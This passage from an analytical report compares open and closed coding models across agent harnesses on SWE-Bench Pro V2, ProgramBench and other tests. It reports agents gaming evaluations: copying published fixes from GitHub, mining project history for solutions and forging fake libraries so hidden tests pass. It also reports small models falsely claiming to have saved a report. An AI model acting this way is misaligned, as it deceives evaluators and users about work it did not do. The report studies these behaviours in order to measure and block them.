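| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
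| MiniMax-M2.1 | Open | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 73.2 | 70.8 | No reliable result |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Open | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 70.2 | 67.2 | 72.6 |
| Best closed model's lead over the best open one | | 3.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

For the six models with complete results, harness variance is 0.4 times model variance, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' finding. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, raises the ratio to 1.4, so whether the harness or the model appears to matter more depends on including that one model.

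This table is also more informative about the gap than the smaller grid. Claude Opus 4.5 leads in every harness, so better tools did not close the gap. Moving from mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, to SWE-agent halves its lead over the open models, but moving to OpenHands hardly changes it. The figures come from a company promoting its own open model, but that company has little reason to inflate Claude's scores.

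The ratio depends as much on the choice of harnesses. The minimal harness lacks routine features such as retries, so part of the gain over it comes from removing avoidable failures. Leaving it out of the grid lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3.

Even the full harness was not strong. Vals AI ran the same three models on all 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a shell, and measured 78.2% for GPT-5.4, 76.4% for GLM-5.1 and 76.2% for Kimi K2.6. The models scored 11 to 16 points lower in the full harness, probably because its limits on steps and response length held them back. GPT-5.4 used at most 100,000 tokens per task in the full harness, compared with about 968,000 in the Vals AI run, which used its highest effort setting.

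Tight limits on input length can also inflate the benefit of a better harness. Lewis tested harness changes that shorten old tool results and interrupt repeated actions. With input limited to 20,480 tokens, the changes raised the number of tasks that the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a limit of 262,144 tokens, the model scored about the same with or without the changes.

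Other studies disagree on whether the harness or the model matters more, possibly because they compare different things. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, changing the harness raised the model HY4's score by 11.0 points, while changing the model made a difference of 5 to 6 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models.

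### One locked harness for every model

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models fairly. The simpler is to run every model in the same standard harness, which they call a "locked" harness. Vals AI does this with mini-SWE-agent. Using one harness removes the mismatches that can shift a comparison by 10 points.

Epoch AI recommends comparing models in a standard harness but measuring the frontier with leading products such as Claude Code. These two purposes match the two meanings of the gap set out earlier. Epoch AI also warns that evaluators who adapt the harness to each model may keep tuning it until the score rises, which makes the models harder to compare.

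The main objection is that no harness is neutral. Qwen's report includes an in-house test of whether models write tool calls in the exact format that each of five coding environments requires. GLM-4.7 succeeded every time in one environment and never in another. The success rate of the closed GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%, while that of the open DeepSeek-V3.2 never fell below 87%. A standard harness can thus handicap either kind of model, depending on the formats the model's developer used in training.

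Results for two newer models show how much the choice of harness can skew a comparison. Red Hat ran both models in Claude Code and OpenCode, and Vals AI ran them in mini-SWE-agent.

| Shared harness | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Qwen3.8-27B (open) | Closed model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 88.6 | 86.0 | 2.6 |
| Claude Code | 86.8 | 86.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode | 83.4 | 94.0 | −10.6 |

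All three are reasonable standards, and each leads to a different answer. These results are much stronger evidence of an interaction than the six reversals, because they rest on 500 tasks and one of the differences exceeds 10 points. They don't favour open harnesses in general, since Qwen3.8-27B scored only 63.2% in Pi, which is also open. Leakage could account for part of the 94.0%. Qwen's researchers saw agents reconnect a repository to GitHub during training to fetch the finished fix, and a harness that makes this easier would raise the score.

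Epoch AI has tried to make its standard harness fairer by offering several tools for the same job. It says models get a shell, an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style `apply_patch` tool. It chose the editing tools because they come from the two leading providers of coding models and other developers often adopt them. A model trained on neither still has to adapt, so the design favours the two closed vendors and developers who copy their tools. The February 2026 upgrade that introduced this version also raised scores significantly, and results from before and after it aren't comparable.

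The evidence is less clear on whether a neutral harness puts closed models at a disadvantage. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared native harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private coding tasks and found no clear average advantage for either. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in its native harness on one kind of work and worse on another. With so few tasks, the comparison could have missed a difference of several points.

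Even when the harness is fixed, the model can vary. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that a service that routes requests to several hosts can supply differently compressed versions under one name. The second problem is more likely with open models because many companies host them.

### A grid of models and harnesses

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a factorial protocol, which varies both the model and the harness, as their own experiment does. The smallest valid version has two models and two harnesses. Evaluators would report both variances, their ratio and the number of reversals. Only this design can measure the interaction between model and harness, so it is needed to determine whether a standard harness can close the gap between open and proprietary models.

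Zhang and colleagues spent only $216 on their small grid of models and harnesses. But at the $2.05 per task that Vals AI paid for Claude Fable 5, running all 500 tasks three times in each of three harnesses would cost about $9,200 for that model alone.

Deciding which harnesses belong in the grid is harder. Adding a poor one raises the harness variance, and there is no agreed list. Zhang and colleagues concede that they have no standard measure of how different two harnesses are.

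Their recommended statistics can also mislead. Partial eta squared, for example, divides the variation due to the interaction by the sum of that variation and the random error. Its value for their own grid, 0.92 out of a possible 1, suggests a very strong interaction, but the error term includes only the tiny differences between repeated runs and leaves out chance variation from the choice of 100 tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses the same two variances on medical tasks but reports the interaction and the variation between runs separately, which makes the source of the differences easier to see. A grid would still need many more tasks, or repeated samples of tasks, to show that an interaction holds beyond the tasks tested.

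### A published harness card

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark score to come with a "harness card", whether or not the evaluator locked the harness. The card has seven headings, with details such as those in parentheses: execution (the step limit), tools (which ones are available and their formats), context (how the harness shortens old history), scheduling (when it retries), observability (what it logs), verification (whether it checks the patch) and governance (which actions it permits). The card for their full harness records a 50-step limit, a 32,000-token input cap and recovery to one of the last three checkpoints.

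Such a card would have saved Mavrin much of the work of recovering gpt-oss's tools from the model. It takes an evaluator almost no effort and, unlike a locked harness, lets vendors improve their software.

Disclosing a difference between harnesses doesn't measure its effect on the score, so a reader who learns that one system retried failed calls and another didn't still can't tell how many points to subtract. Vendors could also try many harnesses and publish an accurate card for whichever gave the best score, a problem that Zhang and colleagues admit disclosure alone may not solve. An outside evaluator also can't document what a closed model's provider does on its own servers.

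## SWE-Bench Pro V2: open models in a one-tool harness

Vals AI and several of the studies above compare models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell. It repeatedly calls the model, runs the tool call and returns the result. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) puts this core loop at 100 lines of code.

The model finds functions by running a search program and reads files by printing them. It edits code with a command that replaces lines, then checks the repair by running the project's tests. The harness never shortens the history, so a long task can end because the history has filled the model's input. *What Does a Harness Buy?* counted about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in each call, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

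SWE-bench created a leaderboard for this harness because the entries on its original leaderboard ranged from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. The harness is also useful for testing the tools argument because it is plain. If an open model performs as well with a shell as a closed model does in its developer's product, then that level of performance doesn't require undisclosed tools.

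### The original test and its repair

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. The test's designers chose public projects with licences that discourage companies from training on the code. GPT-5 led the first results with 23.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score reached 80.3% eight months later. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the test.

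On this first version, the setup could change a model's score a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale's standard harness, while Zhang and colleagues cite 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code, its native harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) measured 51.4% in Terminus 2, which also offers only a command line, and Anthropic itself reported 51.6%. More than half of the 9.5-point difference therefore lies between two generic setups, Scale's and Terminus 2, and cannot be credited to the native harness.

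GPT models depended more on their native harness. In CAIS's runs, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus 2 and 54.7% in Codex, while the older GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repaired version of the benchmark that Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October 2026. The team reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and dropped 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the disputed tasks. The team accepted a rewritten instruction only after another engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, solved the task from the new text.

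In one faulty task, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instruction omitted the rule to remove the `.app` ending, so an agent could pass only by guessing, whatever the model or harness. Every earlier configuration failed. After the engineers added the rule, all five systems in a follow-up check solved the task.

V2 also blocks two ways of passing without solving the task. While the agent works, it can reach only the model over the network, and the testers switch off any web tools that the harness runs elsewhere. Afterwards, they copy the agent's patch into a clean container with a fresh copy of the project and its software, and run the hidden tests there, so other changes the agent made to its working environment no longer count. Each attempt is limited to 50 minutes.

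### Scores near the ceiling

The Hard column covers 51 tasks on which at least two of five model families had failed.

| Model | Type | Harness | All 642 tasks | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | Claude Code | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | Claude Code | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Codex | 96.9 | 90.2 |
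| GLM-5.3 | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 95.5 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | Claude Code | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | Codex | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| Inkling | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9 | 56.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2 | 52.9 |

With only a shell, Kimi K3 solves four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra does in Codex, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It trails Claude Opus 5 by 1.9 points.

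That gap could not have exceeded 2.5 points, because Kimi K3 left only 2.5% of the tasks unsolved. The number of failures is more informative. Claude Opus 5 failed 4 tasks and Kimi K3 failed 16. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, even if they had no failures in common. The closed system is probably better on these tasks, although the difference looks negligible in percentage points.

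A near-saturated test can also hide a large difference on harder work. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash solve about the same number of the 591 tasks outside the Hard split, but GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solves 30.

On Hard, Claude Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 grows to 9.8 points, a difference of only five tasks (50 solved against 45). Two equally good models would differ by that much between 6% and 13% of the time, depending on whether they failed the same tasks. Dan and colleagues accept that the split is too easy to rank the top four systems, which include Kimi K3. Any model whose failures helped to select the split's tasks also starts at a disadvantage on it.

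The closed network doesn't prevent a model from remembering a fix from its training data, a problem that V2 shares with SWE-bench Verified.

### Closed models in their native harnesses

Most of the closed models ran in Claude Code or Codex, while all the open ones ran in mini-SWE-agent. In the earlier notation, the table gives *S(C, N)* for the best closed models and *S(O, K)* for the open ones. That comparison is useful to a buyer, but it can't separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's.

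Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in mini-SWE-agent while looking for faulty tasks, but they published no scores from those runs. The only closed models with published scores in that harness are Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Kimi K3 beats both by a wide margin on Hard, but neither is a frontier closed model.

Other tests suggest that the native harness gave Claude Opus 5 little help, if any. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested the two best closed configurations three times in each harness, on 53 tasks involving software that serves language models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. In their native harnesses, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.6%.

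*What Does a Harness Buy?* found a slight effect in the other direction for Claude Opus 5.5. On 391 mostly easier tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 4 points. If the same 2-point advantage applied to Claude Opus 5 on V2, it would be enough to explain that model's whole lead over Kimi K3, and the V2 data can't rule this out.

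The same study ran a proprietary and an open model in the same harnesses, without network access, on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had expected to take an engineer more than an hour. The table shows how many tasks each model solved and lists repeated runs separately.

| Shared harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 36, 37, 36 | 24, 23 |
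| mini-SWE-agent | 37 | 21, 20 |
| OpenCode | 38 | 27, 27 |

The closed model leads by at least 11 of the 45 tasks, or 24 percentage points, in every harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is one of its developer's lighter models, so this overstates the lead over the best open models. Still, a standard harness with a working set of tools does not close the gap for this pair, and the small differences on V2 do not hold on harder tasks.

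### Three open models in three open harnesses

Dan and colleagues also tested whether mini-SWE-agent had held the open models back. They ran Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling on all 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. They also let commands run as long as necessary, while mini-SWE-agent stops them after 30 seconds.

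| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

(Differences are calculated from unrounded scores.) For the two stronger models, the extra tools made almost no difference. Kimi K3's 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode, which both have the extra tools, is the only statistically significant one among these models' six harness comparisons. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored clearly lower in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode. Since Pi offers more tools than mini-SWE-agent, adding tools evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score.

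The harness mattered more for cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found larger differences for GLM-5.3-Flash, which cost about three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode.

A small harness can still use many tokens if the model takes more steps, because each call repeats the earlier conversation. DeepSeek V4 Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent despite that harness's short instructions.

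### What the 0.3% measures

Dan and colleagues attribute 31.7% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the harness and 0.4% to the interaction between model and harness. The remaining 65.0% is variation between individual runs on a task.

These figures seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. Part of the contradiction arises because Zhang and colleagues compared average scores, in which most of the luck of individual attempts cancels out, while Dan and colleagues compared single outcomes, each a success or a failure.

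If the success rate is *p*, the variance of a single outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). Across the nine combinations on V2, *p* is about 0.94, so this variance is about 0.057. The three harnesses average 94.3% (mini-SWE-agent), 92.2% (Pi) and 95.2% (OpenCode), and the variance of these averages is 0.00016. Dividing 0.00016 by 0.057 gives the 0.3%.

The same calculation on Zhang and colleagues' grid gives about 0.7%, even though their harnesses changed the average score by 10 points. A large harness effect can therefore account for a tiny share of the variation in single outcomes, so the 0.3% is not evidence that harnesses are unimportant in general.

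The two experiments differ even on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues' ratio is 0.2 for the V2 scores instead of 7.8, so scores on V2 vary more between models than between harnesses. At least three features of the experiments could explain the difference between the two ratios.

Zhang and colleagues' three models were closely matched, but the V2 study included Inkling, which is much weaker than the V2 study's other two models. Without Inkling, the ratio rises to 0.8, but both kinds of variation are then so small that the ratio means little.

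The harnesses also differed. Part of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' grid came from fixing failures that a bare harness and tight limits had caused. The V2 study compared three finished harnesses, each with a million-token input limit and no cap on steps, so a better harness had fewer avoidable failures to fix.

The last difference is how close the models were to a perfect score. If a better harness fixed half of a model's failures, Kimi K3's V2 score would rise from 97.5% to just under 99%. A model that started at 52%, as Kimi K2.6 did in Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness, would rise to 76%.

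The same open models' scores vary more across harnesses on a test where they have room to improve. On the general tasks of *Harness-Bench* (2026), Kimi K3 scored between 60.0 and 69.5 across seven harnesses, and GLM-5.3 between 61.8 and 70.3. The closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1. When both models used the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 every time, by 0.7 to 5.7 points depending on the harness.

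*Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that richer harnesses add less over mini-SWE-agent as models get stronger. That fits the small spreads on V2, but the reported gains are in percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, where the strongest models have the least room to improve. The gains may shrink because stronger models need less help from the harness, or because the test is too easy to show how much it helps them.

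*What Does a Harness Buy?* ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some runs unchanged, which shows how much of an apparent harness effect could be luck. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Many of these changes cancel out in a total score, so a real effect on a small set of tasks can go unnoticed. With only 45 tasks, the study would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses about half the time.

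### Copied fixes and forged dependencies

Letting one system look up the answers can distort a comparison far more than these harness effects. While repairing the original test, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the test's 731 tasks, so access to GitHub raised the model's score by roughly 16 points, about eight times Claude Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 on V2.

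The model could still solve two-thirds of the tasks on which it had copied answers, so counting every copied answer as a failure would exaggerate how much copying inflated its score. A rerun with the network closed gives a better estimate. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the test in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

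Leakage affects some models much more than others. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports what happened when the coding company Cursor blocked network access and hid each project's later history. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. These restrictions widened Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 from 12.4 to 19.0 points. On a related test in several programming languages, they narrowed Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.8 to 6.0 points.

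Newer models don't always copy more. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited successful runs on the original test for deliberate shortcuts, most of which involved finding the solution in the project's history. They confirmed shortcuts on 73% of the tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The runs had different harnesses and network settings, so the rates don't measure a fixed tendency of each model. Still, they vary too much for subtracting the same number of points from every score to correct for leakage.

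In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* with web access, open models from DeepSeek and Qwen also looked up answers, fetching the published fix in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and turned off web access.

Their later results cast more doubt on the 94.0% Red Hat measured for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, which put it 10.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Without network access, Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1% in OpenCode on 445 tasks that excluded the 45 hardest. It scored 78.2% and 79.3% in the other two harnesses. Part of the shortfall in OpenCode has another cause, since that harness doesn't continue responses cut off by the output limit. But the open model's large lead in OpenCode is no longer good evidence that an open harness can reverse the gap.

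Network access can distort the gap in either direction. If a vendor tests its closed product with web search and an outsider tests an open model offline, the closed product may gain points by copying fixes that the open model can't reach, which makes the gap look too wide. If only the open model has access, the gap looks too narrow or may reverse. Giving both models access doesn't make the comparison fair either, because one may look up answers more often.

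Forged dependencies are a problem mainly for systems without network access. Some tasks need a software library that an offline agent can't download. In a few V2 runs, the agent made a fake version of the library in its working environment. The hidden tests passed there but failed in the clean container, because the fake was not part of the patch. Grading in the working environment would raise the offline system's score and hide its disadvantage relative to an agent that could download the real library.

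These cases were rare. Dan and colleagues found them in three tasks for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and also found Claude Opus 5 and Inkling forging a library. Three tasks make up about half a point on V2. That is too little to explain the difference between most systems, but it is a quarter of Claude Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3. The study of open models in three harnesses graded patches in the agents' own containers, where a forgery could still have counted toward the score. But its mini-SWE-agent scores match those in the main table exactly, so forgeries probably had little effect on those scores.

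## Qwen and DeepSeek: which parts of a harness raise scores

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored about the same on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in all three harnesses. But those tasks only involve repairing existing code, and a harness may matter more when an agent has to build something larger. *Beyond the Model* tests this by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on three kinds of work. The models fix issues from the original SWE-Bench Pro, use existing repositories to complete practical tasks (GitTaskBench), and rebuild whole programs from scratch (ProgramBench).

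The paper calls both families open-weight, which is doubtful for Qwen. All five Qwen models are labeled Max or Plus, labels that their developer, Alibaba, has mostly used for models it hosts itself. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max only as a paid service, and there is no confirmed release of the other four models' weights under those names. The DeepSeek results are therefore safer evidence about open models.

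### Issue repair

On 300 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, scored 6.0 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest, scored 2.7 points higher. The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped the old DeepSeek-R1 and helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved two more tasks in OpenCode (34.3%) than in mini-SWE-agent (33.7%).

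DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed about two-thirds of the tasks in both harnesses, so a ceiling effect can't explain its result. The logs show that DeepSeek-R1 took only nine steps per task in OpenCode, too few to make much use of the extra tools, which may be why it gained so little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 32 steps per task in OpenCode and made 70 tool calls, often several at once, while in mini-SWE-agent it took 62 steps to make 60 calls.

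On these tasks, it was mainly the older and weaker models that improved. The best open model, which determines the gap to the best closed one, hardly improved.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. If a change of harness alters the outcome of about 12% of tasks, as Lewis found for GPT-5.5, the 95% margin of error on a 300-task comparison is about 4 points. Only the 6.0-point lead exceeds that margin, and the difference between it and the 2.7-point lead could be due to chance.

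The researchers also ran every model with reasoning switched off, which may have favoured OpenCode. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, switching off reasoning for the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score on 45 hard tasks by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 3 in OpenCode. With reasoning on, the same model, the weakest of the seven in that study, scored 71.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 66.6% in the richer OpenCode harness on the larger set of 445 tasks.

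### Whole programs and open-ended tasks

In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It has to learn what the program does by running it on different inputs, which the researchers call probing. The new code can be tens of thousands of lines long.

On a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench's 54 tasks, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both samples are small, but this reverses the pattern for issue repair. A rich harness would widen the gap here if the leading closed models are better at using it than the best open ones. The study couldn't test that because it included no leading closed model from another company.

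The researchers then ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks in four harnesses. They built one of these, NanoHarness, by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. The scores are apparently the average share of tests that the rebuilt programs pass.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 | 2.26 |
| NanoHarness | 50.25 | 51.35 | 1.10 |
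| OpenCode | 51.68 | 52.48 | 0.80 |
| Claude Code | 52.33 | 52.76 | 0.43 |

Claude Code, the only proprietary harness in the table, beats the open harness OpenCode by 0.65 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 0.28 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenCode beats the bare mini-SWE-agent by 7 to 9 points. On this test, then, using an open harness barely lowers an open model's score, provided the harness isn't bare. Claude Code might still give Claude models a larger advantage, since Anthropic develops them together with it.

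The richer harnesses raised both models' scores by 6 to 9 points, and the difference between the two models changed by less than 2 points. If Qwen3.7-Max is a closed model, this is a small test of whether tools can close the gap between open and closed models, and the closed model gained slightly more.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, running in mini-SWE-agent does not seem to have lowered the strongest open models' scores much. On ProgramBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored more than 7 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in either OpenCode or Claude Code.

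### Which components helped

NanoHarness makes it possible to add one component to mini-SWE-agent at a time. The table shows the change in each model's ProgramBench score.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| A task list that the model keeps up to date | Small gain | Small gain |
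| Written guides that the model can open when needed | Small gain | Larger gain than for Qwen |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss |
| All of them together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

A subagent is a separate run that starts with an empty history and a limited set of tools, does part of the job, and reports back to the main agent. One of the task-specific subagents studies how the original program behaves, another compares the original program's output with the new program's, and a third reviews the result before submission. The general subagents follow the usual stages of software development, from analysing requirements to fixing defects. Their reports, which the main agent has to combine, may have little to do with copying a program's behaviour.

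The researchers found that agents in mini-SWE-agent often probed the original program either too much or too little. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing JSON data, Qwen3.7-Max probed the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it made 43 probes and its version passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, it made only three probes in mini-SWE-agent before writing its version. In NanoHarness it made 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the gains aren't typical.

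The task-specific subagents produced the largest gain, but that gain is also the least likely to carry over to other tests. The researchers designed them for ProgramBench, which provides a working program to compare against, and bug reports don't usually come with one. File tools are more widely useful. The combined version also includes the two components that lowered scores on their own. The study didn't test a version without them, which might score higher.

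Context compression, which shortens and summarises the history, cut the text sent to the models by 54% for Qwen3.7-Max and 77% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the agents also stopped much earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped after 54 steps instead of 142. The researchers think compression removed requirements and details of unfinished work that the agents still needed.

Compression can help when the model's input is more limited, as in Lewis's tests. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested three sizes of the open Nemotron-3 and a Mistral model with input limits from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Shortening the history helped most at the lowest limits, mainly because it stopped runs from ending when the input overflowed. Compression in NanoHarness had a budget of 350,000 tokens, so there was less overflow to prevent.

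The same study found that a maintained plan raised the success rate of weaker models but mostly saved money for stronger ones. Ready-made file tools helped models that were poor at shell commands, while the others worked well with a shell alone and cost less that way. On ProgramBench, however, file tools helped two strong models, possibly because writing a large program involves many more file operations than fixing a bug.

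### Small and inexpensive models

Models small enough to run on a laptop gain the most from a better harness. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes an open harness for models with one to nine billion parameters. These models may generate a message that a report has been saved when no file exists. The harness checks the working folder, rejects the false message and makes the model continue the task.

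Wang and Huang ran four open models, from 2 to 35 billion parameters, on 18 tasks in Mingbird and three other open harnesses. Mingbird averaged 0.886 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of the others. In 53 of its 54 runs in the other three harnesses, it stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes.

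Part of this difference comes from a poor fit, because the other harnesses suit large cloud models and Unix systems, while the tests used small models on Windows. Wang and Huang also designed both Mingbird and the tasks. A separate experiment on 18 new tasks gives a better estimate of what the completion checks contribute. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246), and putting the same instruction in the prompt did not make up the loss.

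Large models usually manage this kind of control without help, so a closed frontier model should gain much less from a harness that supplies it. This difference favours open models, but only the very small ones, which are too far behind for it to affect the gap at the frontier.

Larger models often solve about as many tasks in one complete harness as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a test of command-line work.

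| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 to 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | About 840,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1 to 1.5 million |

The largest difference in pass rate is 8 points, or four tasks, and even that could be due to chance. OpenHands-SDK did best when the agent had to write new code, succeeding in 11 of 16 attempts, compared with 6 for each of the others. That fits the ProgramBench results, but it comes from only eight tasks.

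The ratio that Vats and Golev emphasise, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose, is probably much too high. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figure works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. The short instructions in mini-SWE-agent alone take at least that many in a single call, before any history is added. Goose's count probably left out some of the tokens it sent, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

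Better-documented cost differences are smaller. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex easily cost twice as much as a basic harness. That is still a large extra cost if the richer harness solves no more tasks.

### Seven harnesses in Claw-SWE-Bench

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences in success rates. They tested seven harnesses, most built for general assistants rather than coding, on 350 GitHub issues in eight language groups. They ran each combination of model and harness three times. The table leaves out one harness that they had optimised on the test itself.

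| Harness | Qwen 3.6-flash | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek's lead over Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 62.8 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 18.9 |
| OpenClaw | 60.9 | 71.2 | 79.8 | 18.9 |
| ZeroClaw | 58.3 | 69.7 | 76.1 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 56.8 | 69.1 | 76.5 | 19.7 |
| nanobot | 52.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 27.1 |
| GenericAgent | 38.5 | 62.9 | 71.5 | 33.0 |
| Best minus worst | 24.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 | |

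All three models score highest in Hermes Agent and lowest in GenericAgent, so much of the harness effect is common to them. But the weaker harnesses hurt Qwen 3.6-flash most. Its gap to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is 33 points in GenericAgent and levels off at about 18 in the better harnesses. A poor shared harness can therefore greatly exaggerate how far behind a weaker model is, but a large gap remains even in a good one. None of the three is a leading closed model, so we can't tell from the table whether the same happens at the frontier.

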